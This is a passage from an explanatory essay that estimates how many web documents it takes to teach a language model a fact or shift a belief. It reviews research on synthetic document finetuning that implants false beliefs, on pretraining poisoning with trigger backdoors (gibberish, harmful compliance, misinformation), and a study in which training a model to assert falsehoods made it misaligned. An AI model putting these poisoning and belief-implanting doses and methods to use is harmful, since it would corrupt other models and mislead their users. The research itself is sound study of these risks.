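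The exposures were also close together. The whole run took 4,600 steps, so a fact with 300 exposures came up about every 15 steps. By Chang and colleagues' curve, almost three quarters of the gain would remain after a gap that short. The same 300 exposures spread over K2-Horizon's 450,000 steps would be 1,500 steps apart, and only about a quarter of the gain would remain.

Earlier estimates from real corpora suggest slower learning. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), estimated exposures by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Gaber and colleagues think such estimates may be too high, because a text can mention an entity without stating the fact. For example, a forum thread could mention the Ellerby count in one post and a nine-minute drive in another. The beekeeper would overcount even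 more if she searched the web for only the name of her method and counted every hit as an exposure.

### When thousands of exposures teach nothing

Repeating a fact many times does not guarantee that a model will learn it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 70 million parameters on a mix of web text and 320,000 invented biographies. When the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, the models could recall almost none of them. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained sixteen times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

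A fifth of the corpus was divided among 320,000 people, so each accounted for about one token in 1.6 million.

The explanation that Gu and colleagues propose is competition for space. A small model can't store everything, and training favours whatever lowers the total error most for the capacity it takes up. General patterns of web text lower it on nearly every page. A rare fact lowers it on a handful of tokens, so below a certain frequency it isn't worth storing at all, and above that frequency it suddenly is. In their theory the critical frequency depends on the size of the model:

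lowest frequency a model can learn ∝ 1 ÷ (model size)^(*α* + 1)

Here *α* describes how quickly the model's error on web text falls as the model grows. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15.

Two further results support the explanation. Gu and colleagues randomly removed half of a larger set of biographies, so that each remaining one appeared twice as often, and a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. They also added terse entries to a set of real Wikipedia biographies, giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries made up 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned twenty times as many.

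A short, plain statement of a fact therefore has an advantage over a long one, because more exposures fit into the same amount of text. Writing "An Ellerby count takes nine minutes" in a caption or summary does more to teach a model the number than another thousand words about mites.

A 70-million-parameter model is tiny, and facts compete much less for space in a commercial one. But Gu and colleagues found the same sudden jump in models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

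### Why rewording teaches more than copying

A model can memorize a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 people, finetuned them on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained on one fixed biography per person answered 9.7% of the questions correctly, while models trained on five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person answered 96.6%.

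Examining the models' internals showed that the difference came from where they stored a person's details. When the wording varied, a model stored them at the tokens of the name, so a question containing the name could retrieve them. When the wording was fixed, the model spread them over the other words of the biography, and only the original sequence of words could retrieve them. In the beekeeper's case, a model that has seen only copies of "The Ellerby count takes nine minutes" may complete that sentence perfectly but be unable to answer "How long should I set aside for an Ellerby count?"

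Two further findings are more encouraging for someone with only a few restatements. When Allen-Zhu and Li reworded some people's biographies and left the rest alone, the models became better at answering questions about both groups. The reworded biographies taught the models to store details under people's names, even for people whose biographies weren't reworded. A model trained on the web has already seen many subjects described in different ways, so the beekeeper's fact might need fewer versions than an experiment with only biographies suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed questions and answers into the pretraining text. Accuracy on people whose questions the model had never seen then reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person. This result supports turning web pages into questions and answers before training, as some pipelines do.

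The difference was smaller in the OLMo experiment. Exact repeats gave a bigger immediate gain than reworded passages, even on reworded test sentences, but that gain faded faster. By the end of the measurements, the two methods had reached a similar level. Chang and colleagues started from models already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text, and they measured probabilities rather than answers to questions, which could account for part of the difference in results. In both experiments, exact copies helped most with the sentence that was copied. Since developers remove most copies from training data, restatements are the only kind of repetition an author can rely on.

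### When in training the exposure comes

Models don't seem to get better at learning facts as pretraining proceeds. Chang and colleagues found about the same gain per exposure after 170 billion tokens as after 1.5 trillion. The model did forget repeated passages more slowly at the last checkpoint, where *a* for copied sentences fell from about 0.25 to 0.20. This difference disappeared when they trained all three checkpoints at the same learning rate, so the cause was the lower learning rate that developers use towards the end of a run.

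A model retains more of a late exposure because the updates that follow are smaller and fewer. In the OLMo example, a gain disappeared within about 90 billion tokens. K2-Horizon's midtraining alone lasted 1.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times as long, so a single exposure during pretraining would probably leave no trace in the finished model.

### What passes from one language to another

Gaber and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether models can use a fact in one language after learning it in another. They trained models on two languages at once and varied how often each fact appeared in either. They then compared how much an exposure helped when it was in the same language as the question and when it was in the other language. A score of 100% would mean that training on a fact in Arabic helps with an English question as much as training on it in English.

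The score for English and Arabic was 0.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For English and Russian it was 1.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on English and Arabic reached 5.9%, so about 17 exposures in one language would match one in the other. Each score comes from a single training run, and Gaber and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few points.

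To find the cause, they trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except for their tokens. The model transferred almost no knowledge between the copies, even at 7 billion parameters. Separate tokens were therefore enough to prevent transfer, even without any difference in grammar or culture. When the researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent, so that both languages used the same tokens, the score rose to 12.6%. The same change brought Russian to 23.3%.

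Facts may transfer better between languages that share an alphabet. Allen-Zhu and Li report that translating biographies from English into French made the facts easier to extract, and French shares many tokens with English. Gaber and colleagues didn't test such a pair. If the beekeeper wants models to know her method in Arabic, she should assume that the English pages contribute almost nothing and count only the exposures in Arabic.

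### From small models to large ones

None of these experiments used a model with more than about 7 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from models with fewer than 500 million. In this range, larger models learn from fewer exposures. Chang and colleagues measured a bigger gain per exposure in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model's learnability threshold for reworded material was also three to four times as long.

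The exponent Gu and colleagues measured implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often. They checked this against three families of published models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training. In each family, larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects, although the strength of the effect varied by family.

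Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a model that can learn rarer facts doesn't necessarily need fewer exposures to them. If the model and its corpus both grow tenfold, the lowest learnable frequency falls to a fourteenth of its previous value, but the corpus has ten times as many tokens, so the number of exposures needed drops by only about 30%.

The same arithmetic can carry Gaber and colleagues' 300 exposures over to K2-Horizon. It has about 1,000 times as many parameters as their small model, which would lower the critical frequency roughly 3,000-fold, and its pretraining corpus is about 2,100 times as large:

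300 × 2,100 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 210 exposures

This estimate extends a rule from small models far beyond the sizes that Gu and colleagues trained, and it combines two experiments that used different tests. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, it is close to the minimum of 50 to 170 exposures derived from the forgetting curve for a corpus of that size. For a new and uncontested fact in a large model, one or two hundred differently worded exposures is a reasonable working figure.

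## How many documents change a belief the model already holds

One or two hundred exposures might teach a large model how long an Ellerby count takes. The beekeeper's claim that the direction of a hive entrance doesn't matter is harder to teach, because models already give different advice. In the closest experiments, replacing an existing belief usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Those experiments trained finished models on documents that all supported the new claim. An author publishing on the web would probably need more text, and how much more depends on how many other pages give the usual advice.

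### How synthetic document finetuning works

The experiments use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a finished model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers developed it for purposes such as overwriting a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with false information. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) tested it mostly on false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. False claims make good test cases because a model that starts repeating one almost certainly learned it from the new documents.

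The method has five steps:

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and supporting reasons, and draw a list of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists the types of document that might mention it online, such as news articles and textbooks.
3. The language model turns each type into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
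4. It then revises every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
5. The researchers train the finished model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. They usually use about 40,000 documents, once each.

Wang and colleagues then tested the model with four kinds of question:

- a multiple-choice question about details of the new claim
- a choice between the new claim and the truth
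- an open question, with a second model judging which version the answer fits
- a comparison, in which the model reads descriptions of both versions and reasons about which is more likely to be true

The models adopted a wide range of false claims, but not the most extreme ones. Scores on the comparison, the hardest test, fell as the claims became less plausible. Results also varied by test. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but it recognized that the law was false when it read descriptions of both that law and the true inverse square law.

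Machine-written documents were a reasonable stand-in for real pages in one comparison. Wang and colleagues trained one model on real news documents about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and another on machine-written documents about the same kind of news. The real documents were about twice as long, so the researchers gave both models the same number of tokens. The two sets worked about equally well. The comparison covered only new events, so it doesn't show whether real pages are equally good at replacing an established belief.

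### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

A model can repeat a claim when asked about it and ignore it everywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore measured belief depth, which covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning (generality), whether the claim holds up under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model represents the claim internally in the same way as something it learned in pretraining.

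They tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, usually implanting one claim at a time. The claims fell into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No contradicting training data |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
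| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting each claim. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed in the context before a conversation, and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to selected weights so that the model links a subject to a different answer, such as cake baking to 450°F.

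SDF and prompting both generalized well, except on egregious claims in practical tasks. In one such task, the researchers asked the SDF model for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which required it to consider how long ovens last when they run at 450°F. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one detail of a claim without the rest.

Beliefs instilled by prompting held up much worse under pressure than those instilled by SDF. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The SDF models mostly kept their beliefs, except some of the egregious ones, while the prompted models often abandoned theirs.

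In a test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the implanted beliefs held up even when the model reasoned for about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Standard probes classified most claims implanted by SDF or prompting as true. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate the two. These probes identified the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

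The evidence for events after the cutoff is weaker than it looks. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime. The false version, in which the event didn't happen, therefore often seemed likely to the model before any further training.

None of these tests settles whether a model believes anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained with SDF may be playing a role, or may hold a claim only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' work, argues that models have collections of belief-like tendencies and that researchers need better ways to measure the ones they care about. The beekeeper can largely set this debate aside because she wants models to give different advice about hives, and the open questions and practical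 tasks are the most relevant tests of that.

### The dose

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with document sets of four sizes to find out how much text it takes to change a belief. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, a quarter the length of the beekeeper's essay.

| Documents | Tokens | Essays of 2,000 tokens | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | 125 | Usually too few |
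| 2,000 | 1 million | 500 | The belief starts to appear |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 2,500 | Strong belief in subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff |
| 40,000 | 20 million | 10,000 | Further gains, mainly for egregious claims and on the comparison test |

This is at least ten times the working figure for a new fact, but the two figures are measured differently. A document can state its claim several times, and Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories rather than single facts like the nine minutes.

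Repeating documents can partly substitute for adding new ones. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but used fewer distinct documents, the model learned the more plausible claims about as well. For an egregious claim about programming, the model's answers to open questions matched the claim 80% of the time with 40,000 distinct documents, but only 50% of the time with 2,000 repeated ones. Developers' upsampling might therefore make up for a shortage of pages about a plausible claim, but it would help less with one that contradicts basic knowledge.

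Larger models did not need more documents than smaller ones. Across several model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones.

### What makes a document more effective

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the description in places and contained blanks such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise the documents in different ways and compared the results. Making the documents more consistent with the description or more direct about the claim helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

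An error in the earlier study supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief. They later found that the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

The beekeeper should therefore say outright that the direction of the entrance makes no difference. If she spends half the essay explaining the case for a south-east entrance, that half will probably train the model on the advice she wants to replace.

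In another test, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to write them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. More variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on the tests of generality. Forty thousand paraphrases of the beekeeper's argument might be enough for a model to repeat it. For the model to use the argument when planning an apiary, it would also need to appear in other kinds of documents, such as building instructions, club newsletters and accounts of failed colonies.

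Naming well-known people and institutions in the documents changed the model's beliefs no more than using invented names or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. The source does matter when models read conflicting information in their context. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models and found that they preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, although repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this. An unknown author may therefore be at less of a disadvantage in training than in search-based answers, provided her page passes the training-data filters.

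Slocum and colleagues added a note to the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The note weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even when it listed the specific errors. The models could identify the documents as false when asked, but training on them still changed their answers.

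Instructions to pretend had a much stronger effect. A model trained on conversations that told it to pretend the claim was true no longer held the claim once the researchers removed those instructions. They suspect the training changed only how the model plays a role. Similarly, a model might learn only that the beekeeper rejects the usual advice. That risk would be lower if other authors made the same argument.

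**Prior plausibility.** The best predictor of success was how likely the model found the claim before training. Slocum and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions that offered a false answer and a true one:

plausibility = average of ln[P(false answer) ÷ (P(false answer) + P(true answer))]

Suppose a model gives the false answer a probability of 8% and the true answer 72%. The false answer's share of the combined probability is 10%, and the natural logarithm of that share is −2.3. The closer this logarithm is to zero, the more plausible the false claim is to the model. Across the 24 claims, the logarithm explained about 60% of the variation in most of the belief scores (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the scores less well.

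The beekeeper could run this test on a downloadable model before writing anything. Her claim is closest to the subtle grade, since it disputes technical advice without contradicting basic science. Her task is much easier if the model already assigns a 30% probability to "the direction makes no difference" than if it assigns 1%.

### From finetuning to public writing

The SDF figures come from training that differs in several ways from a web author's situation, and most of these differences mean she would need more documents.

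The largest difference between SDF and pretraining is probably that SDF includes no documents supporting the old belief. The model learned that belief earlier, but nothing in the new training reinforces it, whereas in pretraining the model would see the beekeeper's pages alongside the usual guides that support it.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this kind of conflict by training small models from scratch on math problems, each shown once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the right solution got 59% of the probability that an 86-million-parameter model split between it and all the possible errors. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the right solution got about 49%, almost exactly its 50% share of the training data. Models of other sizes also showed no preference for the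 right solution over these consistent errors.

Beekeeping guides that agree with each other resemble a consistent rule, whether or not they are right. If a model only followed the balance of the text, the beekeeper would need about 5,000 comparable pages to match 5,000 that recommend a south-east entrance. If there were 50,000 such pages, even the largest number of documents used in the SDF experiments would be outnumbered. This estimate is rough, because Krestnikov's models were small and his problems were artificial. But the beekeeper has reason to estimate how many pages oppose hers before she relies on the figure of 2,000 to 10,000.

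About half the documents in Slocum and colleagues' main training runs supported the claim, but pretraining would dilute such documents far more. In K2-Horizon's pretraining, a 500-token document would make up about 1/67,000 of a batch. If 10,000 such documents were spread evenly over the 450,000 batches, one would appear every 45 steps. Chang and colleagues' forgetting curve implies that about 62% of a gain is left after 45 steps, so the gains could build up. With 2,000 documents, the gap would be 225 steps and about 46% would be left. Spreading the documents out is therefore less damaging than their tiny share of the corpus suggests, although the curve was measured on invented facts that no other text contradicted. In a small test, Slocum and colleagues trained models on 8,000 synthetic documents, added more ordinary web text, and found that the belief survived, which suggests that dilution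 alone needn't prevent a change in belief.

Every SDF document reaches the model, while most web pages don't reach a training corpus. All the SDF documents also support the same description. Real authors who agree with the beekeeper might give different reasons, add exceptions or mention the claim only in passing, which would make their pages less effective at changing the model's belief.

In SDF, the model is tested right after it trains on the documents, but the effect of pretraining text has to survive the rest of pretraining, midtraining and post-training. Wang and colleagues found that an implanted belief did not weaken when they then trained the model on mathematical reasoning, so unrelated training may have little effect. Training on the same subject, such as beekeeping guides after implanting a belief about bees, could weaken the belief much more.

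Some differences work in the author's favour. Most of the SDF experiments trained only a small set of added weights to save computing power. Wang and colleagues got better results when they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. A page that gets into midtraining would probably also have more effect. The experiments tested whether a model would take the new claim's side, but the beekeeper might be content if models mentioned that some beekeepers doubt the usual advice.

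Filtering can at least be put into numbers. Assume that the total number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, so that she needs the equivalent of 500 to 2,500 essays in the training data. The earlier middle estimate gave each essay a 14% chance of getting in and 1.5 repeats if it did:

500 ÷ (0.14 × 1.5) ≈ 2,400 published essays

2,500 ÷ (0.14 × 1.5) ≈ 12,000 published essays

This doesn't account for opposing text, and it assumes the essays differ enough that deduplication won't remove them. One person is very unlikely to write that much about hive entrances, but a change in what most beekeepers write could plausibly produce that much text.

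### Spread to other beliefs

A successful change can affect more than the belief it targets. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses synthetic document finetuning (SDF) and probes to test how far an implanted belief spreads. For example, training a model on the discovery of a new planet might also make it expect astronomy textbooks to change. In Llama-3 8B, unrelated beliefs stayed largely stable compared with related ones.

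*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tracked factual updates through chains of connected facts and found that they made some previously correct answers wrong, even five links away. The errors extended further in larger models. Opinions can spread too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations. The resulting political shift was smaller on less closely related questions, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias.

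Slocum and colleagues trained their models only on English documents, but the implanted beliefs were equally strong when they asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Gaber and colleagues found almost no such transfer, but they trained much smaller models from scratch on new facts. Changed beliefs may have transferred so easily in Llama 3.3 70B because it already knew these languages and could answer questions about the same subjects in them. If so, English pages might do more to change existing advice in Arabic than to introduce the Ellerby count there.

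A more worrying side effect is that models can become worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found this in 25 models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. They trained these models for comparison with the main subject of their paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a version of SDF that takes the claim from the prompt.

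*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a different risk, using 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. When researchers trained the model to give a false outcome and never admit that it was false, it became misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departed from what its developers intended. Training it instead on a coherent story in which the false outcome had happened produced a different degree of misalignment. A true correction that contradicts what the model has learned looks the same to it as a falsehood. But an essay on hives contains no instruction to lie and would be a tiny part of a corpus, so this experiment is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary public writing.

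### How easily the old belief returns

Contrary information in the context can partly undo an implanted belief. When Wang and colleagues put a description of the truth in the system prompt, the models switched to the true answer on either-or questions, but their answers to open questions and their scores on the comparison changed less. Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask the model whether it was sure, then say that authoritative sources contradicted it. Models trained on a single claim held on to it better than models given it in the prompt.

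These tests don't show how many opposing documents it would take to train the old belief back in. The next model matters more to a web author. If the developer trains it from scratch, it starts with none of the previous model's weights, so the beekeeper's pages would have to get into the new corpus and compete with the guides again.

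## Whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus decides

The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, far more text than most experiments on facts and beliefs use. If corpora grow tenfold from here, must the beekeeper write ten times as much to have the same effect? Two simple rules give opposite answers. Suppose that *n*₀ documents were enough in an experiment with a corpus of *D*₀ tokens, and that the new corpus has *D* tokens:

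fixed count: documents needed = *n*₀

fixed share: documents needed = *n*₀ × *D* ÷ *D*₀

If nothing else in the corpus contradicts an association, the evidence suggests that the number of documents needed to teach it stays fixed as the corpus grows, at least when models grow too. A contested claim probably requires neither a fixed number nor a fixed share, because the model also learns from whatever else people have written on the question.

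### 250 documents at every size

The main evidence that the required number of documents is fixed comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

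They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents with the backdoor, scattered at random. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

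The backdoor never took hold with 100 documents, and it took hold at every size with 250. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so in the largest corpus:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus. That share is more than twenty times larger, but the effect was about equally strong.

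The larger corpora in this comparison were used to train larger models, which can learn rarer patterns, so the effects of dilution and model size could cancel out. By the rule that Gu and colleagues measured for facts, the largest of these models would need about 37% fewer exposures than the smallest, a difference too small for this experiment to detect.

The runs at half and double length separate the two explanations because the corpus grew fourfold while the model stayed the same size. If the backdoor required a fixed share of the corpus, the longer run would have needed four times as many documents as the shorter one. But both needed between 100 and 250, so the number could have grown at most 2.5 times. This backdoor therefore does not require a fixed share of the corpus, and model size cannot explain the result.

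Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many examples of the switch the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

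The number of examples mattered most, but the model needed more of them when many fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, scattering pages thinly through a corpus would not make them less effective.

Later training also matters. Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the examples into the earlier training, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no rule. K2-Horizon's pretraining had 450,000 steps, so a document near the start would be followed by far more clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training, or whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

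Applying their result to current models also requires extrapolation. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times as large as their largest. They used at most 40 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as K2-Horizon, but the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model received about 170 in pretraining alone.

### Why clean text doesn't wash out a backdoor

Backdoors are a favourable case for the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough whatever the size of the corpus, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. A larger corpus therefore adds very little text that could weaken the backdoor by showing normal behaviour after the trigger.

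Adding clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) finetuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that paired a trigger with outdated names for American birds. When they then asked general questions with the trigger present, about 8% of the answers sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. After they added 20,000 similar examples with current bird names and no trigger, that share rose to 72%, but it stayed low for questions without the trigger.

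Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the original 600, the trigger and the questions about birds always occur together, so the training data doesn't show which of them goes with the old-fashioned style. The clean examples show that the style doesn't go with questions about birds, so it must go with the trigger.

The effect still required a minimum number of triggered examples. In a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the rate was 77% with 600 triggered examples but only 8% with 100, although the total amount of training was the same. The kind of clean data also mattered, as unrelated instruction data weakened the effect without removing it. Most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any one page, so a larger corpus probably wouldn't strengthen an association in the same way.

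The nine-minute figure is much like a backdoor, because "Ellerby count" is a rare phrase and no other page contradicts the figure. Neither is true of the claim about hive entrances.

The contrast effect could also add to the risk that a model learns only that this one author rejects the usual advice. If her name is on every page that makes the claim, the guides would strengthen the link between her name and the claim.

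### When dilution stops a model from learning

The biographies that Gu and colleagues mixed into web text show how a fixed count can break down. For a given set of biographies, the number of exposures is proportional to their share of the data multiplied by the length of training:

exposures ∝ share × training steps

When the biographies made up more than 40% of the tokens, halving their share roughly doubled the steps the model needed. The model therefore needed about the same number of exposures to each biography, as expected if the count decides. Below 40%, the steps needed rose much faster as the share fell. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times the steps predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares, so it also needed more exposures to each biography.

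The threshold can be very sharp. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on biographies of only some of the people in their dataset, while keeping the biographies' total share of the corpus constant. When they kept 56% of the people, accuracy was 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each person appeared only a tenth less often, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

The results probably differ from those of the backdoor experiments because the model has limited space, and every biography adds several unrelated details to store. A backdoor is a single rule, and learning it improves predictions over a long stretch of every document that contains it, so it could be worth storing at a far lower share of the corpus than someone's birth date would be.

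The beekeeper's number falls between these cases. It takes up very little space, but it improves the prediction of only a token or two per page. A longer training run also needs more exposures to keep the gaps between them short enough for the gains to build up. A fixed count is therefore a reasonable rule for her fact when the model and its corpus grow together. It is riskier when a developer trains a model of the same size on ten times as much text.

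### Preferences and medical claims

Backdoors are a poor model of beliefs, because a backdoor works only when the prompt contains its trigger, while a belief should affect answers to anyone who asks. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) included a test without a trigger in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They used 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, to try to shift the models' answers to 50 product comparisons, such as which of two brands makes more reliable printers, and 50 factual comparisons, where the inserted answer was always wrong.

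After post-training, the models favoured the inserted answers more often than clean models did, even when the questions were reworded. One 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that California is larger than Texas.

The 0.1% share covered 100 comparisons, so an individual author may need far less text to affect one. If the comparisons shared the 100 million tokens equally, each received about 1 million, or 0.001% of the corpus. That matches the dose at which implanted beliefs began to appear in synthetic document finetuning, although here the rest of the corpus was ordinary text. Essays would probably be less efficient, because the inserted text consisted of short conversations that closely resembled the test questions. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the result doesn't show whether the amount of inserted text or its share of the corpus matters.

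Zhang and colleagues tried smaller shares only for a backdoor that produced gibberish. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, which lies inside that range.

One of the other backdoors, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, didn't measurably survive post-training. Safety training works directly against that behaviour, so the later text may have overridden the earlier text. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

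A study of medical misinformation is closer to the case of a contested claim, because its corpus already contained much accurate medical writing. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on text that included false medical articles. At the larger doses, these articles made up 0.5% and 1% of the tokens. At a much smaller dose, the researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

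That is again 0.001% of the corpus. It produced a measurable change but came nowhere near reversing what the model says about vaccines. A similar amount of text would probably make the beekeeper's view turn up slightly more often, but not nearly often enough to become the standard answer.

In a passage that TechSpot quotes, Alber and colleagues also estimated that the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles. This is the 2,000 articles multiplied by twenty, because the corpus is twenty times as large. The calculation assumes that the required share of the corpus stays fixed. If the required number of articles stayed fixed instead, the answer would still be 2,000.

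Share does seem to govern effects that spread across everything a model writes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text:

relative loss of quality ≈ *C* × (corrupted share)^*a*

They prove that the exponent *a* should be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the share, in which case a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponent they measured wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training. This supports the view that share decides general quality, but it is little evidence about a single claim on one subject, where most of the corpus is irrelevant.

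### What the two rules predict for 15 trillion tokens

The table applies both rules to the beekeeper's two claims. For the claim about the nine minutes, it starts from the 300 exposures that taught invented facts to a 360-million-parameter model, whose corpus was about 1/2,100 the size of K2-Horizon's. For the claim about the hive entrances, it starts from Zhang and colleagues' 1 million tokens per comparison in a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

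| Rule | Uncontested: the count takes nine minutes | Contested: the direction makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 300 exposures | 1 million tokens, or 500 essays |
| Fixed share | 630,000 exposures | 150 million tokens, or 75,000 essays |

The fixed-share figure for the fact doesn't take model size into account. The earlier estimate of roughly 210 exposures does, and it is close to the fixed count.

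The difference between the two estimates for the contested claim is harder to resolve. None of these experiments kept the amount of text supporting a contested claim constant while the corpus grew, so there is no direct evidence for choosing 500 essays over 75,000. Both estimates also ignore the amount of text opposing the claim.

### Counting the competing text

A more useful denominator for a contested claim is the text that addresses the same question. A page about football or tax law gives a model almost no reason to prefer either view of hive entrances. If *C* comparable pages recommend a south-east entrance, and the model follows the balance of the text, then giving the beekeeper's view a probability *p* takes:

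pages needed = *C* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

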